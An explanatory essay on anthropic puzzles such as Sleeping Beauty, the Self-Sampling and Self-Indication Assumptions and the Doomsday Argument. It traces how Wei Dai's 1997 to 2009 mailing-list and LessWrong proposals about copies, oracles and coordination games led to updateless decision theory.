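# Anthropic puzzles as a motivation for updateless decision theory

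## Copies, lost memories and the question of which observer you are

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice. An agent that follows it uses its initial probabilities to work out which overall plan would do best, then does what that plan prescribes for whatever it observes, without first updating its probabilities on the observation. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed the idea in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, and has said that puzzles about copied minds and counting observers first led to it. Those puzzles belong to anthropic reasoning, a field that is older than UDT and has its own disputes.

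The study of anthropic puzzles grew out of a point about biased evidence. Bostrom (2002) begins *Anthropic Bias* with a fishing net that cannot hold anything shorter than six inches. Catching a hundred large fish in this net is no evidence that the pond lacks small ones. Observations are biased in a similar way, because somebody has to exist to make them. The fact that intelligent life arose on Earth shows little about how often it arises on similar planets, since anyone who asks the question will live on a planet where it did. The problem is harder when a world contains several observers who cannot tell which of them they are.

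### Sleeping Beauty

The standard small example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker named it after seeing such examples in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, and *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) made it famous. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her once, on Monday. On tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance, and every awakening feels the same to her. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

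One answer is one half. Beauty knew on Sunday that the coin was fair and that she would wake up. When she wakes, she learns nothing she did not expect, so she has no reason to change her probability.

The rival answer is one third. If the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all awakenings would follow heads, so on any given awakening Beauty should assign heads a probability of one third. But this argument assumes that she should count awakenings rather than experiments, about half of which would come up heads. The same problem arises in deciding how to count her bets.

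Elga's own argument for one third doesn't rely on repeating the experiment or on betting. When Beauty wakes, she is in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. Suppose she learned that the coin had landed tails. Monday and Tuesday would feel exactly alike to her, so she should consider them equally probable. Now suppose she learned instead that it was Monday. The researchers could toss the coin after the Monday awakening, since they need the result only to decide about Tuesday. Her confidence that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads should be one half, so heads and Monday is as probable as tails and Monday. All three situations are therefore equally probable, and since the coin lands heads in only one of them, the probability of heads is one third.

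Both answers have implications that are hard to accept. Someone who answers one half, and splits the other half evenly between the two tails awakenings, gives probability 1/2 to heads and Monday and 1/4 to tails and Monday. On learning that it is Monday, that person must raise the probability of heads to 2/3, even if the coin has not yet been tossed. Someone who answers one third must accept that on Sunday Beauty believes heads to degree one half, yet is already certain that on Monday she will believe it to degree one third, though she expects no new information and no lapse of reason in between. Elga accepted this and took it as a counterexample to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, according to which a person who foresees such a belief ought to hold it already. The dispute has not been settled. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, described opinion as split between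 the two camps and argued that both were wrong.

### The map and the arrow

The problem is hard because, if the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday in the same world. Even a complete history of that world would not tell her which awakening she is now having. This is self-locating uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who, where or when one is in a world, rather than about which world is actual.

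The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates the difference with an example by John Perry. Rudolf Lingens has lost his memory and is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he still does not know who or where he is. In a more extreme example by David Lewis, two gods know every fact about their world, including that one of them lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god he is.

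Bayes' rule, in its usual form, applies to possible worlds. An observation rules out some worlds, and the rest keep their relative probabilities. Beauty wakes whether the coin lands heads or tails, so waking rules out neither. Applied strictly, the rule leaves her credence in heads at 1/2, as it was on Sunday. Anyone who thinks her credence should change needs a further rule about observers.

### Two rules for counting observers

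There are two main candidate rules for anthropic reasoning. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all the actual observers in some reference class, the set of observers you treat yourself as a sample from. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Hardly anybody objects to SSA when the number of observers is fixed. A chapter of Bostrom's book, *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, opens with a hundred prisoners in a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident that he is in a blue cell. The rules give different answers once the number of observers depends on which hypothesis is true, as in another example from the same chapter. A machine tosses a fair coin in an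 otherwise empty world. If the coin lands one way, the machine makes one man, who has a black beard. If it lands the other way, the machine makes two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The rooms are dark at first. Each man knows the set-up and wonders how many men the machine made.

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, writes both rules as simple corrections to a starting probability. Let *n* be the number of observers in a world whose evidence matches one's own, and *r* the number of observers there in one's reference class. Then, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one:

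- SIA: new weight of a world = starting probability × *n*
- SSA: new weight of a world = starting probability × *n*/*r*

In the dark, *n* and *r* are both 1 in the one-man world and both 2 in the two-man world. SSA therefore leaves the odds even. SIA doubles the weight of the two-man world, so the one-man world has probability one third. When the lights go on, the man sees that his beard is black, so *n* is now 1 in both worlds, while *r* is still 1 in the one-man world and 2 in the two-man world.

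| Probability that the machine made only one man | In the dark | After seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SSA | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Refusing both rules and staying at one half throughout, as in the first row, is incoherent. A white beard would have proved that there were two men. If one possible finding would make the two-man hypothesis certain, the other has to make it less likely, so a man cannot coherently give it a probability of one half both in the dark and after seeing the black beard.

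Beauty's position has the same structure, with awakenings in place of men and "it is Monday" in place of the black beard. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, notes that SSA alone leads to one half for her and that adding SIA leads to one third. Neal thinks the arguments for one third are conclusive, but would reach it without either assumption.

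The physicist Ken Olum argues that a person's own existence is evidence that there are many observers. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, imagines an experimenter who takes ten people from a large pool of volunteers if a coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. If she picks them at random, anyone who finds himself in the experiment has good reason to suspect tails. If she promised one particular volunteer a place either way, that volunteer learns nothing about the coin from taking part. Olum holds that existing is like being picked at random, because the promise cannot cover everybody. If the coin lands tails, most of the thousand had no guarantee of a place. Opponents reply that nobody could have discovered that he did not exist, and that a draw from merely possible people has no clear meaning. I find it hard to see what observation could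 settle this.

### The reference class and the end of the world

One difficulty with SSA is that the answer can depend on the choice of reference class. Olum supposes that a coin decides between ten humans in ten rooms (heads) and the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees in another 990 rooms (tails). A human in one of the first ten rooms wants to know the probability of heads. If chimpanzees belong to the reference class, the chance of being human on tails is one in a hundred, so the probability of heads is about 99%. If they do not, it is one half. The answer therefore depends on whether chimpanzees have the mental abilities to qualify for the class, even though the person asking knows he is not a chimpanzee. Neal shows that adding SIA to SSA removes this problem because the size of the reference class cancels out, provided the class includes everyone who might have had one's evidence.

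The Doomsday Argument applies the same reasoning to the human race. Suppose about 60 billion humans have been born so far, and that the total who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A randomly chosen human is a thousand times more likely to be roughly the 60 billionth if the total is 200 billion. Someone who initially gave this first hypothesis, early extinction, a 10% chance must therefore raise it to about 99%, without any evidence about war or disease. Bostrom presented the argument in a July 1997 message headed *The Doomsday argument* on the Extropians mailing list, where Dai also wrote.

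The doomsday argument needs both SSA and the right reference class. Its conclusion follows if the class contains only humans, but may not if it includes a great many other intelligent species. Neal considers this reason enough to call the argument absurd, because the choice of a class expresses no belief about the world and so should not change anyone's beliefs about extinction. SIA also blocks the argument. It initially favours the longer future by a factor of a thousand, which exactly cancels the argument's shift towards the shorter one. But SIA also favours cosmologies with more observers, whatever the physical evidence, and many philosophers consider that worse.

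### Plans, updates and two theories of choice

We now turn from what to believe to what to do, which is the subject of decision theory. Updating means revising probabilities by Bayes' rule after an observation, so that possibilities the observation rules out have zero probability. A policy is a plan that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every observation the agent might make. A policy's planning-stage value, which economists call its *ex ante* value, is its expected value before the agent observes anything.

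In ordinary life it makes no difference whether one chooses a policy in advance or updates on the evidence. Suppose ten patients in a hundred have a disease, and a test comes back positive for nine of those ten and for nine of the ninety healthy ones. Treatment is worth 10 to a sick patient and −4 to a healthy one. A doctor who updates on a positive result puts the chance of disease at one half and expects treatment to gain 3, so she treats. A doctor who chose a policy beforehand would find that treating only the patients who test positive is best, gaining 54 per hundred patients, or 3 for each of the eighteen positive results.

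The two methods agree because the value of a policy at the planning stage splits into separate parts, one for each observation, and an agent who updates picks the best action within each part. This requires that no world contain the same observation twice, and that the reward after one observation not depend on what the agent would have done after another. Sleeping Beauty fails the first condition because on tails she has the same experience on two days, and her policy governs both. The same is true of a mind that exists in several copies. Each occurrence of the decision process, whether a copy, an awakening or a simulation, is an instance, and all instances must follow the same policy.

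How an agent should think about its other instances depends on a second, older dispute. *Another Attempt to Put Sleeping Beauty to Rest* compares Beauty's problem with Newcomb's, in which a person can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the person to take both.

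Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by what they would cause. In Newcomb's problem, taking the second box cannot change what is in the first, so a follower of CDT takes both. A follower of CDT who has a copy in another room also treats the copy's choice as fixed, because their own choice has no causal effect on it.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by how good an outcome the agent should expect if it takes them. In Newcomb's problem, those who take only the closed box nearly always find the million, so an agent who follows EDT doesn't take the thousand. If the agent has a copy in the next room, its own choice is very strong evidence of what the copy is choosing, and EDT takes that evidence into account.

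As usually stated, both theories start from the probabilities an agent has after updating. An agent with copies therefore needs a probability of being each copy, and those probabilities are in dispute. Choosing SIA or SSA doesn't fully solve the problem. Carlsmith, who defends SIA, concedes that under some values and decision theories it leads people to act against the policy they would have committed to beforehand, and adds that SSA has the same defect. He suggests looking for a fix in decision theory and leaving the probabilities alone. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* goes further, proposing that people think of themselves as all of their copies at once and drop anthropic probabilities almost entirely.

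Halfers and thirders agree that on Sunday, before the experiment starts, the coin has an even chance of landing heads. Beauty can compare whole policies using that probability alone. This raises the question of whether an agent can decide well without using the probability of being a given copy, if nobody can agree on what it is.

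## Choosing for every copy at once: the mailing-list proposals of 1997 to 2002

Dai came to that question from a puzzle about belief. On 20 September 1997, in a first message to the Extropians list titled *copying related probability question*, Dai (1997) described an experiment in which an experimenter puts a volunteer to sleep and tosses a fair coin. On heads, the experimenter makes an exact duplicate of the volunteer, places the two in identical rooms and wakes them both. On tails, the experimenter makes no duplicate and wakes the volunteer in one of the rooms. Nobody who wakes can tell whether they are the original or a clone. Each must give the probability that they are a clone and the probability that the coin landed heads. The original then learns that they are not a clone and gives the probability of heads again.

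Dai could see two possible sets of correct answers.

| Question | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being a clone | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Probability of heads, on waking | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability of heads, once the original knows they are the original | 1/3 | 1/2 |

SSA and SIA give these answers for the machine that makes one or two bearded men, where the man with the white beard corresponds to the clone. Dai preferred set B but admitted that the reasons were not very convincing.

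Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), who later founded LessWrong, defended set A. The subject learns nothing about the coin from waking up, so the probability of heads stays at one half. If the coin landed heads, the subject has an even chance of being the clone, so the overall probability of being the clone is one quarter. When the original learns that they are not a clone, that quarter is ruled out, leaving one half for tails and one quarter for heads. The probability of heads is then one third.

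Dai's reply (1997) started from the third question. Suppose someone wakes from an ordinary sleep and is told that they are not a clone, but that somebody tossed a coin during the night and would have duplicated them on heads. Dai thought the probability of heads was one half, just as it would be if the coin tosser would only have boiled a glass of water on heads, because rearranging some matter out of sight is no evidence about the coin. If so, "heads, and I am the original" is as probable as "tails, and I am the original". On heads, being the original and being the clone are equally likely, so all three situations have the same probability. Heads therefore has probability two thirds for someone who doesn't know whether they are the clone. Elga's argument about Sleeping Beauty, published three years later, has the same form.

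Yudkowsky did not accept the comparison, because learning that you are not a clone could be evidence about the coin only in the cloning case. The next day, Dai (1997) asked about intermediate cases, where the clone has a 1% defect, or a 10% defect, or the experimenter kills it as soon as it wakes. It is hard to say where in this series the answer should change from one third to one half.

Dai also tried an argument from betting. Someone who gives heads a probability of one third should be willing to lose $3 if the coin landed heads in return for winning $1.50 if it landed tails. But the coin is fair and the experimenter can offer the original this bet in every run, so the subject loses 75 cents a run on average.

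The programmer Hal Finney (1997) replied that cloning changes how much a loss matters. Suppose a subject stakes $200 on tails against the experimenter's $100. If the coin landed tails, one person is $100 richer. If it landed heads, two people share the $200 loss, and together they can earn twice as much as one. Each person therefore stands to gain or lose $100, so it may be rational to accept the bet even though the experimenter profits on average. Bostrom (1997) added that clones may or may not care as much about the others' money as about their own. A losing bet therefore cannot refute set A without an assumption about how much the copies care about one another's money.

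Bostrom also asked the list for ideas on the reference class problem. Dai (1997) answered that the copying problem had an obvious reference class, one's potential clones, and that something like SIA held for it if set B was correct. In a comment on *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*, Dai (2012) recalled having no interest in AI when writing the 1997 message and wondering how people would deal with probabilities once minds could be copied.

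In January 1998, Dai (1998) invited the Extropians to join a new mailing list, the everything-list, for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist. Dai recommended Bostrom's work on the Doomsday Argument and papers by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark. One proposed topic was how to assign probabilities to which universe one is in. If every universe exists, all of them are actual, so ordinary uncertainty about the world becomes self-locating uncertainty. A rule for counting observers then affects everything a person believes, not just their answers to a few puzzles about clones.

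Choices were also harder to understand on this view. We usually take the effects of a choice to be the events that would not have happened without it. Dai objected that this definition makes no sense if all universes exist, because there is only one collection of all universes and every decision is already part of it. Bostrom (1998) quoted this objection in a reply on the list.

### The oracle

By 2001 Dai no longer thought that the reference class was easy to choose. Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, called it a serious problem and proposed a way of making decisions that avoids it. The example is an oracle, a machine that answers questions in order to serve some goal, such as maximizing social welfare. The oracle is not sentient, so most proposals for the reference class leave it out, and it cannot reason as if it were a random member of a class to which it does not belong.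 It can still use a complete theory of what exists, as follows:

1. It simulates all possible worlds and finds every instance of itself that is about to answer the question in hand. It ignores instances whose measure, the weight attached to a world or an observer, is too small to matter.
2. For each possible answer, it works out roughly what would happen across all the worlds together if every one of these instances gave that answer.
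3. It gives the answer whose consequences are best for its goal.

The oracle never needs the probability of being one instance rather than another. Dai argued that people can follow the same procedure. Suppose someone offers you a bet on a coin that has already landed. You have instances in worlds where it landed heads and in worlds where it landed tails, and none of them can tell which one it is. You can compare the outcomes if they all accept with the outcomes if they all refuse, without asking how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

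Suppose everyone who wakes in the 1997 experiment may take a bet that pays $3 on heads and costs $4 on tails, and that the subject gives heads and tails equal weight, as everyone does before the toss. If all copies accept, two people win $3 each on heads and one person loses $4 on tails. A subject who cares about the total should accept, because the average gain is 1/2 × 6 − 1/2 × 4 = $1. But if the money goes to the subject's family, which collects only once however many copies accept, the average is 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 4, a loss of 50 cents, and the subject should refuse. A person who looked only at their own bet would accept it with the probabilities in set B and refuse it with those in set A. Under Dai's procedure, the same person can accept in one case and refuse in the other, because the choice depends on where the money goes.

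The physicist Jacques Mallah replied to Dai the following day with several objections. He worried that the oracle's simulations might be so good that they contained conscious thoughts, even when the question was only whether to buy one can of vegetables or two. His more serious objection was that any reasonable goal depends on conscious thoughts and their measure. To evaluate such a goal, the oracle must identify conscious thoughts and weigh them, which brings back part of the reference class problem. Someone betting on a coin also has to know whether thoughts of having seen heads or tails have the greater measure. Mallah called each kind of thought's share of the total measure its effective probability.

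Dai answered that a goal may concern any property of the whole structure of computation. Someone might care about unconscious computations, or value thoughts in a simulated world differently from thoughts in their own world. Dai considered a goal unreasonable only if it was contradictory or self-defeating, and these goals are neither. The oracle could therefore have a goal that ignored any thoughts arising inside its own calculations, and nobody could show on purely objective grounds that this was a mistake.

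This deals with the claim about reasonable goals better than with the claim about measure. The oracle uses measure to decide which instances to ignore, and it needs weights again to trade a gain in the heads worlds against a loss in the tails worlds. Mallah was right that something in the procedure still functions as a probability, although it is a weight on worlds and need not depend on the number of thoughts in them. In *relevance of the real measure*, Dai (2001) argued with Finney that December over whether such weights are facts or preferences.

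Mallah conceded that decision theory is for getting what you want, while anthropic reasoning is for finding things out. Dai replied that without a decision theory, nothing constrains how anyone reasons about observers, and "you might as well believe anything if it has no effect on your actions." This is a strong claim, since a cosmologist may want to know whether the existence of observers favours a large universe without having anything to decide.

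### A bit of pi

Dai next argued directly against SSA. The argument resembles a puzzle that Dai (1999) had sent to the Extropians. Twenty people wake up in a universe. Ten of them each have a different number from 0 to 9, and the other ten all have the same number, a particular digit of pi too far along for anyone to calculate. Each person sees only their own number and has to guess the digit.

The best guess seems to be one's own number, and Bostrom replied that this follows from SSA. Eleven of the twenty people hold the right digit, so someone who reasons as a random member of the group should be 55% confident in their own number. The calculation treats all ten digits as equally likely beforehand, and Dai wanted to know what justified this, since the digit of pi has a definite value and is not random.

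The 2002 experiment also uses pi, but it tests what SSA implies for choices. Finney had asked whether it would be better to run a very pleasant experience twice, identically, or to run it once and then a slightly less pleasant one, and he did not know the answer. Dai had argued that it was a matter of preference, but then noticed that SSA did not seem to allow this. Dai (2002) set out the conflict in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect* as follows.

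An experimenter copies a subject, and the original only watches. The copy, A1, learns that the experimenter will make three more copies, A2, B1 and B2, and run all four on identical computers. Each of the four will see a number and must guess the millionth binary digit of pi, which none of them knows. E1 is a very pleasant experience, and E2 is slightly less pleasant.

| Copy | Number it sees | Correct guess | Reward for a correct guess |
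|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The true bit | The number it sees | E1 |
| A2 | The true bit | The number it sees | E2 |
| B1 | The opposite bit | The other number | E1 |
| B2 | The opposite bit | The other number | E1 |

The experimenter immediately halts any copy that guesses wrong, and halts the rest at the end. A1 has to choose a strategy before the further copying. If all four copies guess the number they see, A1 and A2 are right, and the result is one E1 and one E2. If all four guess the other number, B1 and B2 are right, and the result is two E1s. A1 can be certain of these outcomes without knowing anything about pi.

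Under SSA, as Dai first applied it, each copy assigns probability 1/4 to being any one of the four. Suppose E1 is worth 10 and E2 is worth 9. Guessing the number seen has an expected value of 1/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 9 = 4.75, and guessing the other number has one of 1/2 × 10 = 5. Guessing the other number has the higher expected value whenever E1 is better than E2, however slightly. So someone who wants their copies to have different experiences apparently has no rational way to act on that wish.

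Dai proposed that the subject think of themselves as all four copies at once. Each strategy then leads to a known pair of experiences, and the subject chooses the pair they prefer. A person may think E1 better than E2 and still prefer one of each to two of the same. On this view, SSA is only an approximation, which works when the value of a pair of experiences is close to the sum of their separate values.

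SSA requires only that each copy assign probability 1/4 to being each of the four. Dai then multiplied these probabilities by the value of one copy's experience, which assumes that the other copies' experiences make no difference to that value. This assumption is harmless if the values of the copies' experiences add up, so the conflict depends on whether they have to.

Finney thought that they did, and argued this in the discussion that followed Dai's message. He first imagined a single universe and a choice between E1 for certain and an even chance of E1 or E2. Preferring the gamble would be irrational, because it can only turn out the same or worse. He then supposed that the universe splits in two, and that the choice is between E1 in both branches and E1 in one with E2 in the other. People inside a branch have no information that they would lack in a single universe, and perhaps could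 never discover which theory was true, so the preference should stay the same. Finally, he replaced the branches with copies who never interact, and argued that if a preference for variety was irrational in the earlier cases, it is irrational here too. A twentieth apple is worth less than the first because the person eating it is sick of apples by then, but this is no reason to avoid apples in twenty separate universes.

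Dai accepted the single-universe case but rejected the next step. Dai argued that although we have no sensory information about other branches, we can use a theory to infer what happens in them, and this may be enough to change what we value in our own. Dai also pointed out that decision theory had made progress by dropping unnecessary constraints. Early theories required people to maximize expected money, and later ones allowed utility to be any function of money. The requirement that the experiences of copies add up might be another such constraint.

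Dai also offered an evolutionary argument. Copies who seek out different experiences will together have more knowledge and skills than copies who all do the same thing, and so will have a competitive advantage. When Finney questioned this, Dai agreed that the argument applied only to copies within one universe.

Another reader, Russell Standish, objected that variety is worth having only if you still have the first experience when you get the second, whereas the copy who receives E2 never has E1. This is a reasonable point about experiences, but a few hours later Dai noted, in a reply to Finney, that the rewards could also be prizes that the copies win for the original. Someone may like a television better than a stereo and still prefer one of each to two televisions. Because the prizes go to a single owner, neither Standish's objection nor Finney's argument from separate universes applies.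 In this version, the value of a pair of prizes is clearly not the sum of their separate values, and SSA still seemed to recommend the two televisions.

### Copies as players in a game

On 27 June 2002 Dai withdrew the claim against SSA in a postscript. On 15 July, in *SSA and game theory*, Dai (2002) explained that the mistake had been to leave out game theory, which is necessary because several people are making decisions that affect one another, even though they are copies with the same preferences.

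Dai used a simpler game to show this. Two copies of a subject, A and B, each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. If A chooses 1, the subject wins a good television, and otherwise a worse one. If B chooses 1, the subject wins a stereo, and otherwise a good television. If only one prize were on offer, the subject would like the good television best and the stereo least. But the subject would rather have a television and a stereo than two televisions.

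Dai gave no numbers, so suppose the good television is worth 5 by itself, the worse one 3 and the stereo 2. The pairs need their own values because, for example, the stereo might only connect to the good television.

| A chooses | B chooses | The subject wins | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Good television and stereo | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | Two good televisions | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | Worse television and stereo | 4 |
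| 2 | 2 | Worse television and good television | 6 |

The June method evaluates one prize at a time. It gives option 1 a value of 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 2 = 3.5 and option 2 a value of 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 5 = 4, so it recommends option 2. This is a poor recommendation because two copies who follow it get 6 when they could have had 10.

In the corrected analysis, each copy still assigns probability 1/2 to being A and 1/2 to being B, as SSA requires, but values everything the subject wins. The next step is to find a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. If you expect the other copy to choose 1, choosing 1 yourself gives 10. Choosing 2 gives 4 if you are A and 7 if you are B, or 5.5 on average. You have no reason to switch, so both choosing 1 is an equilibrium.

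With these values, however, it is also an equilibrium for both copies to choose 2. If you expect the other copy to choose 2, you get 6 by choosing 2, while choosing 1 gets you 7 if you are A and 4 if you are B, which is again 5.5 on average. Dai allowed for this, and answered that the copies can agree on option 1 beforehand, or coordinate on it implicitly, since it leads to the better equilibrium. In the message, Dai wrote "option 2" both for the choice that thinking of oneself as A and B together permits and for the choice that SSA and game theory support, but the inequalities require option 1 in both places.

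So SSA is compatible with the right choice in this game, and Dai was justified in withdrawing the claim that SSA was incorrect. But the equilibrium test alone does not select the right choice, so the copies need to coordinate. A copy who follows the 2001 rule assumes that the other will make the same choice, so it compares 10 with 6 and takes option 1 without needing an agreement.

Dai acknowledged that the earlier rule works here, but gave it up because of another game, the Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners, A and B, can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each serves one year. If both defect, each serves five. If only one defects, that prisoner serves three months and the other serves ten years. (Dai's description swaps the three months and the ten years, but the calculation that follows uses them as given here, as in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma.) Neither prisoner can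 remember whether they are A or B, and each wants a short sentence for themselves.

If you think of yourself as both prisoners, you will cooperate, because one year each is better than five years each. Dai considered this counterintuitive. The game-theoretic analysis with SSA gives a different result. Suppose you expect the other prisoner to cooperate. Whether you are A or B, you will serve one year if you cooperate and three months if you defect, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Defecting is also better if the other prisoner defects, because you will serve five years instead of ten.

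How much this counts against the rule of 2001 depends on who the prisoners are. If they are two strangers who have lost their memories, nothing connects one's choice with the other's, and the rule should not treat them as instances of a single agent. If they are exact copies in identical cells, using the same decision process on the same information, they will choose alike, so the only possible results are one year each or five years each. It is far from obvious that a sensible person would choose five. In the television game, Dai had counted only matching choices as possible outcomes, and doing the same here would have favoured cooperation.

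The example does show that the earlier proposal is incomplete, though. All instances of the oracle have the same goal, so it is clear which consequences are best. The prisoners' goals conflict, so choosing the best answer for all instances requires knowing whose prison sentence matters.

Dai used the equilibrium approach again in a more general proposal, a framework for decisions in a multiverse, which *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 11 August 2002. In this framework, an agent does not know which universe it is in or which observer-moment (a single moment in an observer's experience) it is. The observer-moments it might be can want different things, as the prisoners do.

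To test a strategy *a*, the agent supposes that every observer-moment it might be follows *a*. It then works out how well it would do by following another strategy, *a′*, at one of them while all the others kept to *a*:

expected value of *a′* = sum of P(*s*) × P(*m*) × P(*c*) × *u*, over all *s*, *m* and *c*

Here *s* is a description of the entire multiverse, and P(*s*) is its probability assuming everyone follows *a*. The second factor is the probability of being observer-moment *m* if *s* is true. The third is the probability that *c* correctly describes what would follow if *m* switched to *a′*, and *u* is the value of that result from *m*'s point of view. The strategy *a* is an equilibrium if no alternative has a higher expected value than *a*. In the television game, *m* is copy A or copy B with probability 1/2 each, and the formula gives the same 10 and 5.5 as before.

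The framework combines the philosopher James Joyce's version of causal decision theory with the economist Barton Lipman's work on agents who do not know all the logical consequences of what they know. Dai (2002), in *decision theory papers*, had recommended Lipman's paper to the everything-list in April. Dai needed Lipman's work because an agent who knew every logical truth about a multiverse of all consistent universes would have nothing left to decide. The framework therefore allows descriptions of the multiverse to be false or even inconsistent, as long as the agent cannot tell.

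Dai left much of this open, including how to assign the probability of being a given observer-moment. Raising that probability and lowering the corresponding utility by the same factor doesn't change any expected value, so Dai concluded that nobody can say what the probabilities should be without also saying what the utilities should be.

### What was already updateless in 2001

The oracle of 2001 is already updateless in several respects, and UDT has more in common with it than with this framework. The framework brings back the probability of being a particular observer, which Dai had tried to do without, and it changes one observer-moment's choice at a time, whereas the oracle changes the answers of all its instances together. The oracle judges each answer by its effects on the whole collection of worlds, without first deciding which of those worlds it is probably in. It learns from a question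 which instances its answer will control, but it does not use the question to change the weights of the worlds.

The coin example is not a hard test of this, however. The person facing the bet has indistinguishable instances in the heads and tails worlds, so nothing they have seen rules out either result. Dai did not discuss an agent who sees how the coin landed and still gives weight to the other outcome, which is the part of UDT that many people find hard to accept. The oracle also chooses an answer to one question at a time. Dai did not describe a policy covering every question it might receive, or explain how instances with different information should coordinate.

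It also remained unclear what it means to suppose that all one's instances answer differently if every universe exists and the answers are already fixed. Dai (2006), in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, came closer to explaining this. An ideal decision maker would identify the mathematical structure that corresponds to itself, find the larger structures that contain it, and decide which of them it cares about. It would then deduce what each option implies for those structures and choose the set of consequences it likes best. Brent Meeker objected that such an agent seems to stand outside the structures while choosing. Dai replied that the agent is itself a structure that makes decisions, and that it cannot deduce its decision in advance. If a method for this existed, one could build an AI that applied it to itself and then did the opposite.

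The 2006 message contains no search for an equilibrium and no probability of being a particular observer, so Dai had returned to something like the oracle's procedure three years before UDT. Dai had earlier proposed a formula for the weight of each observer, which *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* traces to a message of January 1999. According to Dai's later note on *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, Dai moved away from this formula before arriving at UDT.

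Dai (2009) published the algorithm that became UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The stated aim was to combine ideas from discussions on LessWrong with a few of Dai's own. Yudkowsky had not published his own decision theory, and Dai saw little hope that he would soon. The post does not mention the oracle or explain why Dai returned to the idea. Two months earlier, Dai had asked on LessWrong whether one of the basic axioms of expected utility still makes sense under self-locating uncertainty (*indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, 2009).

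## From self-locating uncertainty to an algorithm that does not update

The axiom that Dai questioned in June 2009 was the Axiom of Independence, which concerns gambles that share a possible outcome. Take any outcomes A, B and C, and any probability *p* above zero. Under the axiom:

A is better than B if and only if *p*A + (1 − *p*)C is better than *p*B + (1 − *p*)C

Here *p*A + (1 − *p*)C means getting A with probability *p* and C otherwise. Suppose you like tea better than coffee, and a coin toss will decide whether you get a hot drink or a slice of cake. You should ask for tea as the drink, even if you think cake goes best with coffee, because you will never have the drink and the cake together.

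Because of this axiom, people can evaluate a choice one possible world at a time. They multiply the value of the result in each world by the probability of that world, then add up the products. If the value of tea in the heads world depended on whether there was cake in the tails world, there would be no separate values to add.

Dai objected that this reasoning fails when *p* is the probability of being at a particular place in the world. If you might be either an original or a clone, both people exist. What happens to one can physically affect the other and can also change what you want for the other.

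### The vaccine game

Dai's example was a game in which someone copies you in your sleep. You and your clone wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works.

Dai gave no probabilities, so suppose that exactly one of the vaccines works and that each is equally likely to work. The two copies have the same information and think alike, so they press the same button.

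| Both press | Original gets | Clone gets | Chance that at least one is immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vaccine A | Vaccine A | 1/2 |
| B | Vaccine B | Vaccine B | 1/2 |
| C | Vaccine A | Vaccine B | 1 |

You should obviously press C, but this answer is hard to get by the usual method. Let *q* be the probability that you are the original, *u*(A) the value of "I get vaccine A", and *u*(B) the value of "I get vaccine B". Then pressing C is worth *q* × *u*(A) + (1 − *q*) × *u*(B). This is an average of the two values, so it can't be higher than both, and C can never come out as the best button. This is true for every *q*, so neither SSA nor SIA can help. The mistake is to assume that "I get vaccine A" has a fixed value. If the other copy also gets vaccine A, your dose adds nothing, but if the other copy gets vaccine B, your dose raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 1.

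The alternative is to evaluate what happens to both copies. Whether you are the original or the clone, pressing C then has the same consequence, "the original gets vaccine A and the clone gets vaccine B", which is certain to succeed. The calculation becomes *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 1, which is 1 for any *q*, so the probability of being the original does not affect the result.

Dai concluded that "the probability of being at a location" would have to get its meaning from its use in some extended decision theory. Until someone provided such a theory, it was unclear what people arguing over Sleeping Beauty disagreed about.

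The argument depends on the copies sharing a goal. Like the television and stereo in the 2002 example, the vaccines serve that shared goal, and their combined value isn't the sum of two separate values. If you cared only about your own immunity, "I get vaccine A" would have a fixed value and the usual method would work. The game therefore shows only that a probability of being the original is sometimes useless for making a decision, not that it is always meaningless.

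One reader restated the game without copying. Two people sit in separate rooms with buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number", and they win $100 each if they press buttons for different numbers. The reader asked what was so interesting about this. The right button is obvious in both versions, but game theory covers decisions by two people, whereas expected utility theory is supposed to cover one person deciding alone, and it is unclear whether a person and their clone count as two people or one.

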